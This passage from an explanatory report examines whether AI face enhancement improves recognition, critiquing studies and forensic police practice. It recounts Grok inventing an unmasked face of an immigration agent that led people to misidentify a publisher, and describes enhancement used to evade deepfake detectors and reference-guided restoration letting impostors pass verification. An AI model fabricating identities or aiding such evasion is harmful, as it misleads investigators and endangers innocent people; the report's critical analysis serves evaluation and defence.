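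The inequality does not make enhancement useless, because real matchers do not use all the information in an image. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a simple problem with two classes. They proved that suitable processing improves a classifier trained on any finite number of examples, even though it could not improve an ideal one. With equal numbers of training examples in each class, the error rate is approximately:

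error = Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

*S* measures how well separated the classes are, *d* is how many numbers describe each image, and *N* is the number of training examples per class. Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. The next table sets *S* at 4 and compares a classifier that uses 10,000 numbers per image with one that uses 100, after processing that preserves the difference between the classes:

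| Training examples per class | Error with 10,000 numbers | Error with 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% |

An ideal classifier would have an error rate of 2.3% with or without processing. Processing helps here because it removes variation that the classifier has too few examples to learn to ignore. The proof assumes that the processing preserves the difference between the classes, which face enhancement may not do.

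Enhancement can help a fixed matcher, which is what most operators have, for a simpler reason. The matcher was trained mainly on sharp photos, so it handles blurry or noisy images less well. Enhancement can make an image more like the training photos, which lets the matcher use information that was already there. Turgeman and Tirer consider a gain unsurprising if the processing does reduce the difference from the training data. However, in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), restoring every image made both matchers tested less accurate.

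The limit depends on the information the software starts with, so adding real evidence raises it. Another frame may show an eye that was blurred in the first. A measurement of the camera's blur can help the software work out what the scene looked like. A second photo of the same person can show a mole that is not visible in the damaged one. Han and colleagues argue that beyond some level of damage, faithful restoration is impossible without extra information about the person.

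### Training an enhancer to preserve identity

A network trained only to reproduce pixels may get the background and skin tone right but change the shape of the eyes. Developers therefore often add an identity loss, which uses a matcher to compare the enhanced face with the original sharp photo. With *e* for the matcher's embedding, a common form is:

identity loss = 1 − cos(e(enhanced photo), e(sharp photo))

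*Verification of Very Low-Resolution Faces…* (Ataer-Cansizoglu, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that minimised the distance between the two embeddings. The researchers enlarged faces of about 6 by 6 pixels eightfold and tested the results on a large collection of web photos. A network trained on pixel error ranked a same-person pair above a different-person pair 84.8% of the time. Training on embedding distance raised this to 89.1%, although the pictures were much less accurate pixel by pixel. The researchers used the same matcher for training and testing, so other matchers might have gained less.

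Li, Chen and colleagues call this problem "metric leakage". When they trained LAFR with an identity loss from the matcher ArcFace, ArcFace's measure of identity error fell from 42.45 to 38.42. But the average error in facial landmark positions rose from 2.750 to 2.895, and pixel accuracy fell too. ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and skin texture, so its loss does little to penalise an enhancer for getting them wrong. The researchers kept a different identity loss, based on a model trained to match pictures with text, and used ArcFace only for testing.

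Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration*, checked their results with a second matcher. On badly damaged photos, adding an ArcFace identity loss raised the average similarity to the true photo from 0.345 to 0.609 when measured with ArcFace, but only from 0.675 to 0.743 when measured with FaceNet, which was not used in training. FaceNet's scores varied less throughout this test, so training with ArcFace does not explain the whole difference between the two gains. FaceNet's result is still better evidence that the faces improved.

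Even a separate matcher may have been trained on similar photos and share some of the same weaknesses. High similarity to the true photo does not show how often the enhanced faces resemble strangers, so a sound test also needs pairs of images of different people.

Joint training goes further than an identity loss by training the enhancer and the matcher as one system. Guo and colleagues pass the recognition error back from the matcher, through the alignment step, to the enhancer, which learns to make changes that improve recognition. Joint training increased the gain from enhancing selected videos by about 0.4 percentage points, averaged over three recognition measures.

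Training both networks together can work worse than training them separately. Ataer-Cansizoglu and colleagues got much worse results with joint training, probably because the available photos were too few to learn so many weights.

### Restoration guided by a photo of the person

Reference-guided restoration uses good photos of a person to repair a bad one. Niu, Zhang and Qing (2026), in *IConFace*, describe a system that accepts up to three reference photos and adapts a general image generator called FLUX:

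1. The generator receives the damaged photo and the references as separate sets of image patches, so it can copy local details such as moles.
2. The matcher AdaFace turns each reference into an embedding. The system averages these, giving more weight to longer embeddings, and uses the result to steer the whole face.
3. Another part of the system repeatedly feeds in the structure of the damaged photo, so that the pose and expression follow it.

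This works well for its intended purpose. IConFace preserved 160 of the 167 moles, scars and similar marks that appeared in both the true photo and at least one reference photo. That is an improvement for a family album, where everyone knows who is in the picture.

However, most of the system's identity loss rewards similarity to the references rather than to the true photo. The true photo's share of the loss is 0.25 × (1 − its similarity to the references), or 7.5% when that similarity is 0.7.

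The next table shows average ArcFace similarities on three tests. "Best rival" is the highest result among five other reference-guided methods.

| Test | True photo to references | IConFace output to references | IConFace output to true photo | Best rival's output to true photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Test-Ref | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.726 | 0.808 |
| FFHQ-Ref, moderate damage | 0.687 | 0.688 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
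| FFHQ-Ref, severe damage | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.654 |

On the first two tests, IConFace's output was slightly more similar to the references than the true photo was, but several rivals' outputs were closer to the true photo. On severely damaged photos, IConFace's output was the closest to the true photo. When it received only one reference for these photos, its output had a similarity of 0.742 to that reference, so a matcher would score the restored photo as a stronger match than a typical clean photo of the same person.

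That evidence comes largely from the reference. On severely damaged photos for which three references were available, the output's similarity to the true photo was 0.143 without a reference and 0.665 with one. Niu and colleagues always supplied photos of the right person, so they did not test what happens when the reference shows somebody else.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested their own system with a wrong reference. The output mostly followed the damaged face if it was still roughly recognisable, but the reference dominated if the face was almost unrecognisable. *Overcoming False Illusions in Real-World Face Restoration with Multi-Modal Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) presents the reference's influence as a feature, using another person's image and identity data for face swapping.

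This makes the method dangerous in verification. In an invented example, an impostor claims to be Anna, and the camera takes a very blurred photo with a similarity of 0.10 to Anna's reference. The system restores the photo using Anna's reference as a guide, and the similarity rises to 0.60. If the threshold is 0.40, the impostor passes. The reasoning is circular because the system assumes the claim it is supposed to check. An impostor would also benefit from submitting the worst image the system accepts.

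The data processing inequality applies here too. A reference image shows what Anna looks like, but a verification system already has that information because it compares the probe with her reference. Blending the reference into the probe therefore adds no information about whether the probe shows Anna.

Comparing the result with a different photo of Anna would not solve the problem. In Niu and colleagues' test on severely damaged photos, supplying one reference photo raised the output's similarity to a second, withheld photo of the same person from 0.099 to 0.605. A search has the same weakness if the software restores the probe separately with each candidate's photo, because each restoration can make the probe look more like that candidate. Reference-guided restoration is therefore suitable only when other evidence has already established who is in the image, and its output should not then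 be used as further proof.

### Effects on deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors often look for small irregularities in skin texture, edges or fine image patterns. Enhancement can smooth these away or replace them with more natural-looking detail. *Realism to Deception* (Saeed, Haq and Malik, 2025) tested six detectors on fake videos processed with smoothing filters, GFP-GAN or both. Accuracy fell for all three types of detector, and many enhanced fakes passed as real. Combining skin smoothing with GFP-GAN was the most effective at evading detection. The paper does not report how many of the same fakes passed before enhancement, so its pass rates do not show how many of the misses enhancement caused.

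Fraudsters can enhance a fake before submitting it, so *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) includes enhanced images in its tests. Operators cannot stop fraudsters from doing this, but a system that enhances every poor image on arrival may also remove the traces that would have exposed a fake. Generative restoration could also leave new traces in a genuine photo and cause a false alarm. The system should therefore keep the original file, run authenticity and quality checks on it, and enhance only a copy.

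## What happens to recognition accuracy after enhancement

Enhancement helps only if the matcher gets more comparisons right with the enhanced images than with the originals. In published tests, the change in overall accuracy ranges from a loss of 59 percentage points to a gain of 55. Differences in test design probably explain much of this variation.

### Early results

Li, Prieto and colleagues (2018), in *On Low-Resolution Face Recognition in the Wild*, compared five ways of enlarging small faces. They took two frontal video frames of each person, shrank one frame, enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels and used it to search for the other. The table shows how often the right person was among the top ten results, for the 500 people with the best original frames:

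| Method | 21 × 15 pixels | 16 × 12 pixels | 11 × 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 80.8% | 53.2% | 15.6% |
| Sparse representation | 87.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| SCN (deep network) | 69.6% | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| LapSRN (deep network) | 78.4% | 56.4% | 20.4% |
| SRGAN (deep network) | 75.4% | 53.4% | 16.2% |

Sparse representation, an older method that assembles a picture from a dictionary of small learned patches, did best at every size. Ordinary interpolation beat all three deep networks on the largest faces, although LapSRN did better than interpolation on the smaller ones. The researchers blamed artefacts that the deep networks added to badly degraded faces. They also tried interpolation and SRGAN on real surveillance photos reduced to 16 by 12 pixels and got much worse results than on shrunken video frames of the same size.

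An earlier study cited in the survey by Li and colleagues found that super-resolution could improve recognition of faces larger than 32 by 32 pixels but helped little with faces of 8 by 8 pixels.

Newer networks produce far more convincing faces, but recognition results are still inconsistent. Norman and Farid (2024), in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, tested deblurring and super-resolution for forensic use. They later reported that applying these methods indiscriminately had not improved recognition.

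The effect of enhancement also depends on the matcher. *OODFace* (2024) tested GFP-GAN and CodeFormer with a wide range of matchers. On artificially distorted faces, CodeFormer raised accuracy by 1.36 percentage points on average, but the effect on individual matchers ranged from a loss of 4.45 points to a gain of 11.10. Restoring photos with altered contrast lowered accuracy by 1.58 points on average.

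### Enhancing every image in a lineup

Norman and Farid went on to test whether software could help by turning faces to the front and restoring them, in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (December 2025). They used 491,414 web photos of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities, and built lineups in this way:

1. The software picks a source photo.
2. It finds the five photos most similar to the source and puts them in the lineup as lookalikes.
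3. It adds another photo of the person in the source photo.
4. The lineup counts as a success if the matcher ranks that sixth photo first.

The researchers enhanced the lineup photos but not the source photo. To turn the faces to the front, they tried NextFace, which builds a 3D model of the head, and CFR-GAN, which generates a frontal face and fills in hidden parts.

| Processing of the lineup | ArcFace | FaceNet |
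|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

The researchers compare the last row with slightly different starting accuracies, 89.5% for ArcFace and 73.0% for FaceNet. By that comparison, enhancing all the images lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for ArcFace and 4.3 points for FaceNet. Applying CodeFormer after turning the faces recovered some of the lost accuracy, except when CFR-GAN turned the faces and ArcFace recognized them.

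The combination of CFR-GAN and CodeFormer did rescue many failures. With ArcFace, 31.9% of the lineups that had failed now succeeded. But there were more than eight successful lineups for every failed one, so even a modest rate of damage among the successes outweighed the rescues:

change in accuracy = f × r − (1 − f) × b

Here *f* is the share of lineups that fail without enhancement, *r* is the share of those failures that enhancement rescues, and *b* is the share of successes that it breaks. For FaceNet, the researchers report a rescue rate of 42.1% and a breakage rate of 21.5%, and with these rates the formula gives the reported loss of 4.3 points. For ArcFace, the loss of 11.7 points implies a breakage rate of about 17%. The paper gives this rate as 60% in one place, but a rate that high would have reduced accuracy to only about 39%.

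Enhancing every image improves accuracy only if *f* is greater than b / (r + b). With these rates, the threshold is about 34% for both matchers. If the rescue and breakage rates stayed the same, an operator whose matcher fails on one image in ten would lose accuracy, while one whose matcher fails on half its images could gain. The same enhancer can therefore look useful on very poor footage and harmful on fairly good photos.

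### Enhancing only the images that fail

An operator could avoid most of the breakage by enhancing only the images that need it. The researchers give ArcFace's accuracy with "selective" enhancement as 92.8%, which is 3.3 points better than with no enhancement. That figure matches the result of repairing every known failure:

89.5% + 31.9% × 10.5% = 92.8%

The same calculation for FaceNet gives 73.0% + 42.1% × 27.0% = 84.4%. The paper reports this figure and labels it "oracle-selective" because the researchers used the right answers to decide which lineups to enhance. The 92.8% is evidently an oracle figure too. No operator can reach it, because they would have to know who is in the picture to know which searches had failed.

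The researchers also built a classifier that predicts failures without the right answers. It combines 20 smaller models, half of them tuned to avoid false alarms and half to catch as many failures as possible. In a test on 48,965 images, it produced these results:

| Classifier's flag | Lineups enhanced | Effect of enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (the lineup had failed) | 3,178 | 221 rescued |
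| Wrong (the lineup had succeeded) | 292 | 31 broken |

By these counts, selective enhancement produced a net gain of 190 successes, or about 0.4 percentage points. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since enhancement turned seven failures into successes for every success it turned into a failure. But the system had to enhance 3,470 lineups, or about 18 for each extra success.

When the classifier flagged a likely matcher failure, it was right more than nine times in ten, and it found just over half of all failures. However, enhancement corrected only 7% of the flagged failures, compared with 31.9% of failures overall. A likely reason is that the easiest failures to predict come from the worst images, which are also the hardest to repair. A selector therefore needs to predict whether enhancement will help, rather than whether the matcher will fail.

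The evidence for partial improvements is also weak. Among failures that enhancement did not fix, the right person's rank changed by +1 to +4 in 8,936 lineups and by −1 to −5 in 5,221. The researchers number first place as 0, so a positive change should mean a worse rank, and they describe the average change of 0.53 as half a place worse. On that reading, more of these lineups got worse than got better, although the researchers took the larger number of positive changes as a promising sign.

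Every lineup contained the person being searched for, so the test could not show whether enhancement makes false matches more likely when that person is absent. The classifier would also need retraining for any matcher other than ArcFace, because each matcher fails on different images.

### Long-distance video

Guo and colleagues designed a selector that predicts whether enhancement will improve recognition. They tested it on long-distance BRIAR footage, using AdaFace to match faces and a network to remove the blur and shimmer caused by air turbulence.

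| Measure | No enhancement | All videos enhanced | Selected videos enhanced | Selected videos, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs accepted (FMR of 0.1%) | 62.6% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| Right person in top 20 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Enrolled people missed (FPIR of 1%) | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Enhancing everything improved verification but made both kinds of search slightly worse. With the selector, the system missed fewer enrolled people, but its top-20 result was still lower than with untouched video. Only joint training of the enhancer and matcher beat untouched video on all three measures, by an average of one percentage point.

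The selector works on each video in four steps:

1. The software takes a sample of the frames, including pairs of neighbouring frames that capture the rapid shimmer.
2. A video network, which the researchers had trained beforehand and then frozen, summarises the frames.
3. One small network estimates the quality of the video from this summary, and another estimates how enhancement would change the right person's rank.
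4. The system skips enhancement if the estimated quality is already high or the rank is likely to get worse.

To train the second small network, the researchers enhanced videos of known people and gave each one a label:

label = e^((old rank − new rank) / old rank − 1)

A video scores 0.37 if the right person's rank stays the same after enhancement, 0.61 if it rises from tenth to fifth, and 0.14 if it falls from tenth to twentieth. In about 63.5% of the 1,689 training videos, the right person ranked first both before and after enhancement, so the researchers gave extra weight to videos where the rank changed. They estimate that more than 70% of videos need no enhancement, so skipping it for those videos saves a lot of computing time.

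The training videos came from an "internal BRIAR test set", and the researchers do not say whether it overlaps with the footage in the table. If it does, the selector had an advantage that it would not have on new footage.

The gains are also close in size to the differences between two reports on what appears to be the same system. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) gives a verification rate of 62.9% without enhancement, rather than 62.6%, and a top-20 result of 87.7% with the selector, rather than 86.9%. It also describes missing 51.6% of enrolled people after enhancing everything as an improvement, whereas the table above shows a slightly worse result. These differences make it unclear whether a gain of half a percentage point is real.

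Enhancement gave more consistent results when it was designed for the type of damage in the images. On a subset of long-distance videos with strong turbulence, it raised the share of videos for which the right person was among the top five matches from 37.75% to 39.18%, and among the top 20 from 45.29% to 46.70%. As described earlier, training the matcher on real poor-quality footage had a much larger effect.

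The same experiments show that picture quality is a poor guide to recognition accuracy. When the researchers trained the enhancer further using only the recognition error, its pixel accuracy fell from 31.94 to 15.69 decibels, but the share of same-person pairs accepted barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.6%.

### A reported rise from 29% to 85%

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain. The researchers used the image generator FLUX with an add-on for faces and a text prompt to preserve the person's identity. They describe a test with two photos of each of 3,000 people. One photo served as the reference, and they compared it with eight versions of the other, one undamaged and seven with different kinds of artificial damage.

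They report that enhancement raised ArcFace's accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. The last column of the table converts their percentages to counts out of 21:

| Version of the photo | Before | After | Equivalent counts out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21 → 21 |
| Colour clipping | 85.7% | 100.0% | 18 → 21 |
| Photo of a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% | 7 → 20 |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% | 2 → 18 |
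| Speckle noise | 9.5% | 81.0% | 2 → 17 |
| Gaussian blur | 4.8% | 90.5% | 1 → 19 |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% | 52.4% | 1 → 11 |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 0.0% | 71.4% | 0 → 15 |

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/21, so the results seem to come from 21 people, or from some grouping of the 3,000 people in each row that the researchers do not explain. If the percentages were calculated from 3,000 people, one more correct match would change a percentage by only 0.03 points, and about one in 45 of the possible results would be a multiple of 1/21. All 12 figures between 0% and 100% fit the pattern, so coincidence is practically impossible.

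A sample of 21 would make the individual rows very uncertain. For example, a result of 17 out of 21 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 95%. The researchers' margin of error for the overall gain, about 1.3 points either way, would also be much too narrow.

The average given for accuracy before enhancement, 29.1%, does not match the table either, where the eight rows average 31.0%. Those rows include the undamaged photos, which needed no enhancement. Without them, the averages are 21.1% before enhancement and 82.3% after, so including them raises both averages but makes the gain look smaller.

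A rise from 1 correct match to 19 is too large to be due to chance, even with a sample of 21. But the low starting point may be partly due to the threshold, which the researchers set at a similarity of 75%. In tests by Cooper and Farid (2026), ArcFace gave pairs of clear photos of the same person an average similarity of only 0.71. A threshold of 0.75 on that scale would reject more than half of such pairs, but the undamaged photos in the table all passed, so the scale or the pairs must differ. If the threshold was strict for blurred photos, lowering it might have recovered some matches without enhancement.

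The most serious gap is the lack of a false match rate. NIST (2026) warns that a search with an image restored by generative AI may find the right person but may also return a false match. An enhancer that makes all faces look more typical could raise similarity scores for strangers as well as for genuine pairs. Suppose that the threshold is 0.40, that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that enhancement adds 0.15 to every score:

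| | Original images | Enhanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Average same-person score | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average different-person score | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Same-person pairs accepted | 31% | 84% |
| Different-person pairs accepted | 0.02% | 2.3% |

A test that counted only same-person pairs would show a large improvement, even though the enhancer had not made them any easier to separate from different-person pairs. False matches would be about 100 times as common. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would bring false matches back to their old level, but it would also return the share of same-person pairs accepted to 31%.

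It is unclear whether anything like this happened in the test by Ugail and colleagues. They report a precision of 98.1% after enhancement, which suggests that few of the declared matches were wrong, but they do not describe the different-person comparisons used to calculate it.

*OSDFace* (2024), which introduces a fast restoration method, uses a better design for this purpose. It tests ArcFace on 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs, with simulated air turbulence at several strengths. It reports that restoration widened the gap between the two groups' scores, which a uniform rise in scores could not do. But the damage was again artificial, and 3,000 different-person pairs are too few to measure a very low FMR, because at a rate of one in 10,000, most tests of that size would contain no false matches.

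### Removing masks

After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, internet users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. The invented face led people to misidentify the agent as a newspaper publisher. Cooper and Farid then measured how closely faces unmasked by AI resemble the real person.

In their first experiment, they deleted the lower half of 400 faces and asked AI tools to complete the pictures. The average ArcFace similarity to the original was 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok, which they tested on 80 of the faces. Pairs of different people averaged 0.04. The completed pictures had an advantage over ordinary same-person pairs because their top half came from the photo they were compared with.

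The second experiment removed this advantage. Cooper and Farid collected news photos of 91 US senators in masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The table shows the share of senators whose unmasked picture failed to match:

| False match rate | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
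| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

For clear photos of the same person, the failure rate stayed below 0.005% in every row. The lenient thresholds are of little use in a large search, although they look tolerable for unmasked faces. Limiting false matches to about one in a gallery of a million people requires an FMR of one in a million, and at that rate the search would miss roughly half of the people sought.

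The results also varied from one attempt to the next. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT remove the mask from one senator's photo 100 times, and the similarity to the official portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. In their figures, ArcFace's threshold for an FMR of one in a million is about 0.42, so the same photo could pass or fail depending on which attempt an investigator used.

These FMRs may be too low, because Cooper and Farid set the thresholds using real photos of different people. Generated features may be more typical than real ones, which would make strangers match more often. The strictest thresholds also rely on a bell curve fitted to the scores, since 400 faces are too few to measure a rate of one in a million reliably. Senators are famous, so the AI tools may have been trained on many pictures of them and done better than they would with an unknown person.

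Cooper and Farid did not run the matcher on the original masked photos, so their results do not show whether removing the mask helped or hurt accuracy. Either is possible, because the generated mouth and chin add no evidence about the person, but the matcher may work better on unmasked faces.

### Security-camera footage

In October 2026, researchers in India published a test with real indoor footage, *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*. The test set contains 1,581 poor images of 130 people, along with good photos taken separately. Without enhancement, the matcher picked the right person for 62.60% of the images. The next table shows the results for four enhancers, first as their developers supplied them and then after further training:

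| Enhancer | As supplied | Further training on artificially damaged photos | Further training on real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.77% | 67.81% | 3.23% |
| TSD-SR | 64.45% | 70.08% | 33.33% |
| CodeFormer | 57.69% | 59.20% | 40.20% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.46% | 67.49% | 62.75% |

Used as supplied, two enhancers slightly improved recognition accuracy and two reduced it. The largest gain was 2.17 points, or about 34 more correct results. With CodeFormer, accuracy remained lower than on the original images even after further training.

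Training the enhancer on real footage went badly because the researchers had no sharp version of each poor image. They had to pair it with a good photo from another occasion, in which the person might have a different pose and expression. An enhancer cannot learn to repair an image from a photo that also differs in these ways.

Training on artificially damaged photos gave the best result, a gain of 7.48 points for TSD-SR. That figure may be too high. The researchers say that no one appears in both the training and test sets, but the training footage fills 223 folders, and the whole dataset has 223 people, including the 130 in the test. If the enhancers trained on photos of the test subjects, they could have learned those people's features, which would not help an operator searching for someone new.

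The matcher, Inception-ResNet-v1, is also an old design, and switching to a newer one might have raised accuracy more than any of the enhancers did. Everyone in the test was in the gallery, and the researchers plan to measure false matches in future work. These results are therefore far from enough to support their claim that enhancement is "necessary".

Using several frames may be more promising than enhancing one, because other frames contain real evidence. dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, developed a system called FASR++ that works as follows:

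1. A network turns several poor images of the same person into embeddings.
2. Another network merges the embeddings in pairs, by averaging each pair and adding a learned correction, and the system averages the results.
3. A diffusion model enlarges one further poor image, guided by the merged embedding.
4. The system generates two versions of the face and averages them, which reduces the effect of random differences.

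The developers report better verification and identification than with competing methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, and Quis-Campi, a surveillance collection. Part of the benefit may come from merging the frames, which can be done without generating a new picture, so an operator should also try comparing the merged embedding directly with the references.

### How to judge an enhancement claim

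A buyer or investigator can check a claimed improvement against these points:

1. **The comparison without enhancement.** The test should use the same image pairs and matcher with and without enhancement. It should also include cheap alternatives, such as plain interpolation, a newer matcher or a threshold suited to poor images.
2. **False matches.** The researchers should enhance different-person pairs too and reset the threshold so that the FMR is the same before and after. A claim about searches needs probes of people who are not in the gallery.
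3. **Rescues and breakages.** A net figure hides how many correct results the enhancer spoiled. If it rescues 60 of 1,000 comparisons and breaks 45, the net gain of 15 could easily be due to chance.
4. **The images.** Real footage from similar cameras is the best evidence. Results for artificial damage should appear separately for each type and severity, without undamaged photos in the average.
5. **The number of people.** Thousands of images of 20 people say little about how the enhancer treats other faces. Readers can also check whether the percentages fit the stated sample size.
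6. **The selector.** If the system enhances only some images, it must choose them without knowing the right answers. The people in the test should not appear in the selector's training data.
7. **The enhancer's training.** The test subjects should be absent from this data as well. If a matcher guided the training, the test needs a different matcher.
8. **Repeated attempts.** For an enhancer that gives varying results, the researchers should fix the number of attempts and the rule for combining them in advance. Reporting only the best attempt exaggerates accuracy.
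9. **Missing faces.** Undetected faces should count as failures both before and after enhancement. Otherwise, an enhancer could appear to improve accuracy by making the hardest faces undetectable.

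## When no second photo can be taken: police and forensic searches

A detective with one blurred frame from a security camera can search with it, process it first, or give up on it and look for other evidence. Mistakes are also more serious than at a border gate, because a false match can put an innocent person in jail.

### Why a search always produces a suspect

Unlike verification, an investigative search starts with no claimed identity and often applies no threshold. Without a threshold, the search returns a list of candidates even when the suspect is not in the database. A person then decides whether any of the candidates is the suspect.

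Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the database contains the suspect in half of them, and the software ranks the suspect first in 60% of that half. The top candidate is then the right person 300 times and somebody else 700 times. If better images raised the 60% to 95%, the top candidate would still be wrong 525 times, 500 of them because the suspect wasn't in the database.

A larger database is more likely to contain the suspect, but it also contains more lookalikes. If a share *p* of strangers' photos score higher against the probe than the suspect's own photo does, and the database holds *N* photos of strangers, then:

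expected strangers ranked above the suspect = N × p

The next table assumes that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the suspect's reference photo scores 0.75 against a sharp probe and 0.45 against a blurred one. These scores are invented, but two of the database sizes are real. St. Louis police search more than 250,000 mugshots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). A Florida system called FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit over a wrongful arrest.

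| Photos in the database | Strangers above the suspect, sharp probe | Strangers above the suspect, blurred probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.03 |
| 250,000 | almost none | 8 |
| 38.5 million | almost none | about 1,200 |

With the blurred probe, the suspect would rank around ninth in the St. Louis database, where an examiner might still notice the face. In the Florida database, the suspect would rank too low for anyone to look that far, and the first pages would show only other people. Real databases contain siblings and other close lookalikes, so even a sharp probe would do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

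Even with a threshold strict enough to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of 250,000 photos has a 22% chance of returning at least one stranger, and a search of 38.5 million returns 38 or 39 strangers on average.

People then have to choose from the list, and they make mistakes too. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional face examiners have an average error rate of about 30% in simulated tasks of this type. In a Detroit theft case, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates. She later testified that his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair matched the thief's well, according to the Washington Post.

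### From the recording to the candidate list

The main published guidance on preparing a probe is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024), also known as E3445-24. ASTM is a standards organisation whose forensic science committee wrote the document. Together with later guidance on generative AI and the rules that Detroit's police adopted in 2024, it suggests this order of work:

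1. **Decide whether the image is fit to search.** A photo that meets international standards for face images normally needs little or no preparation. Processing may help if the photo is small, heavily compressed or badly lit, or if the face is turned or has an unusual expression. Some images are too degraded for processing to improve the search. Before reaching that conclusion, an investigator should get the original video file and look for a better frame.
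2. **Make the fewest changes needed.** An operator can process the whole image or only part of it, for instance by brightening a shadowed cheek.
3. **Record each change.** ASTM requires notes and an audit trail. Detroit's rules require the report to show the probe both in its original form and with any enhancements.
4. **Search.** The operator should save the whole candidate list with its scores, because a single name taken from it hides how close the other candidates came.
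5. **Compare the candidates with the original image.** The processed version has done its job once the search is over, and it plays no part in deciding whether a candidate is the person in the picture.

The last step limits the damage that processing can do. Suppose brightening makes a nose look narrower, and the search returns a man with a narrow nose. An examiner may notice the mismatch in the unedited frame, but will see in the brightened version the same false resemblance that put him on the list. The practice therefore covers only the preparation of images for an automated search, and leaves one-to-one comparison by a person to other standards.

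This protection works only if the original shows enough detail to rule people out. A blurred face with only a few pixels between the eyes could belong to thousands of people, so comparing a candidate with it proves very little. Processing is therefore most defensible on images of medium quality, where an examiner can see distinguishing features but the software struggles with the lighting or size.

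Processing such images can be reasonable. A detector may miss a dark face altogether, making a search impossible unless the image is brightened. A missed lead can leave a violent offender free, while a false candidate whom the examiner rejects at the last step only takes up some working time. But ASTM warns that the effect varies between recognition systems and that processing can make results worse. Many systems already adjust the image internally, so a picture that looks better to the operator may work less well in the software. ASTM International (2024) quotes one of its members, Lora Sims, as saying that all processing should be minimal.

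Trying many versions can also bring more innocent people under suspicion. An operator who searches with five versions of a probe and looks at 20 candidates for each may see up to 100 people, at most one of whom is the right one. The record should include the versions that returned nothing useful, so that a defence lawyer can see if a client appeared in only one search out of five and ask what was different about that version.

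### Generative AI on police images

NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (January 2026) warns investigators about the risks of generative tools. OSAC, the NIST-administered forensic standards body that wrote it, knew of no research on how widely investigators use such tools with face recognition.

In one example, a search with a frame from a security camera returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. Somebody then enlarged and sharpened the frame with a generative tool and searched again, and the right person was no longer on the candidate list. The tool had changed the apparent shape of the mouth by sharpening it too much, and had added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth that the camera had not recorded.

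Although one case does not show how often enhancement loses a true match, it illustrates why operators should always search with the original image too, even if it looks hopeless. A strict threshold might also have hidden the right person in the first search, because the score was low.

The reverse error, a high-scoring impostor, is more dangerous for the public. OSAC adds that a tool's training data can shift a face's apparent age or racial features. Its document calls for "extreme caution" rather than a ban, and shares ASTM's rule about comparing candidates with the unedited image. Experiments with generated faces, including the unmasked senators described earlier, support that caution.

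### Edited probes in New York

Even before generative AI made it easy, police searched with facial features that weren't in the original photo. In April 2017, a store camera in New York recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The picture was pixelated and showed only part of his face, and a search with it returned no useful candidates. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. From the results, they chose a candidate who seemed to resemble the man in the store, and officers arrested that candidate for petty theft.

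The search had selected people who looked like Harrelson, and the only link between Harrelson and the thief was one detective's impression that they looked alike. The detectives did compare the man with the picture of the thief, as the later standards require, and he may have been the thief.

New York police presentations from 2018 describe other edits. Detectives closed a suspect's open mouth by pasting in the lips of a model they had found online. They replaced closed eyes with somebody else's open ones, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and merged photos of two people who looked alike. A matcher processes the edited parts of a picture the same way as the rest, so a high score may reflect the pasted features as much as the suspect's own.

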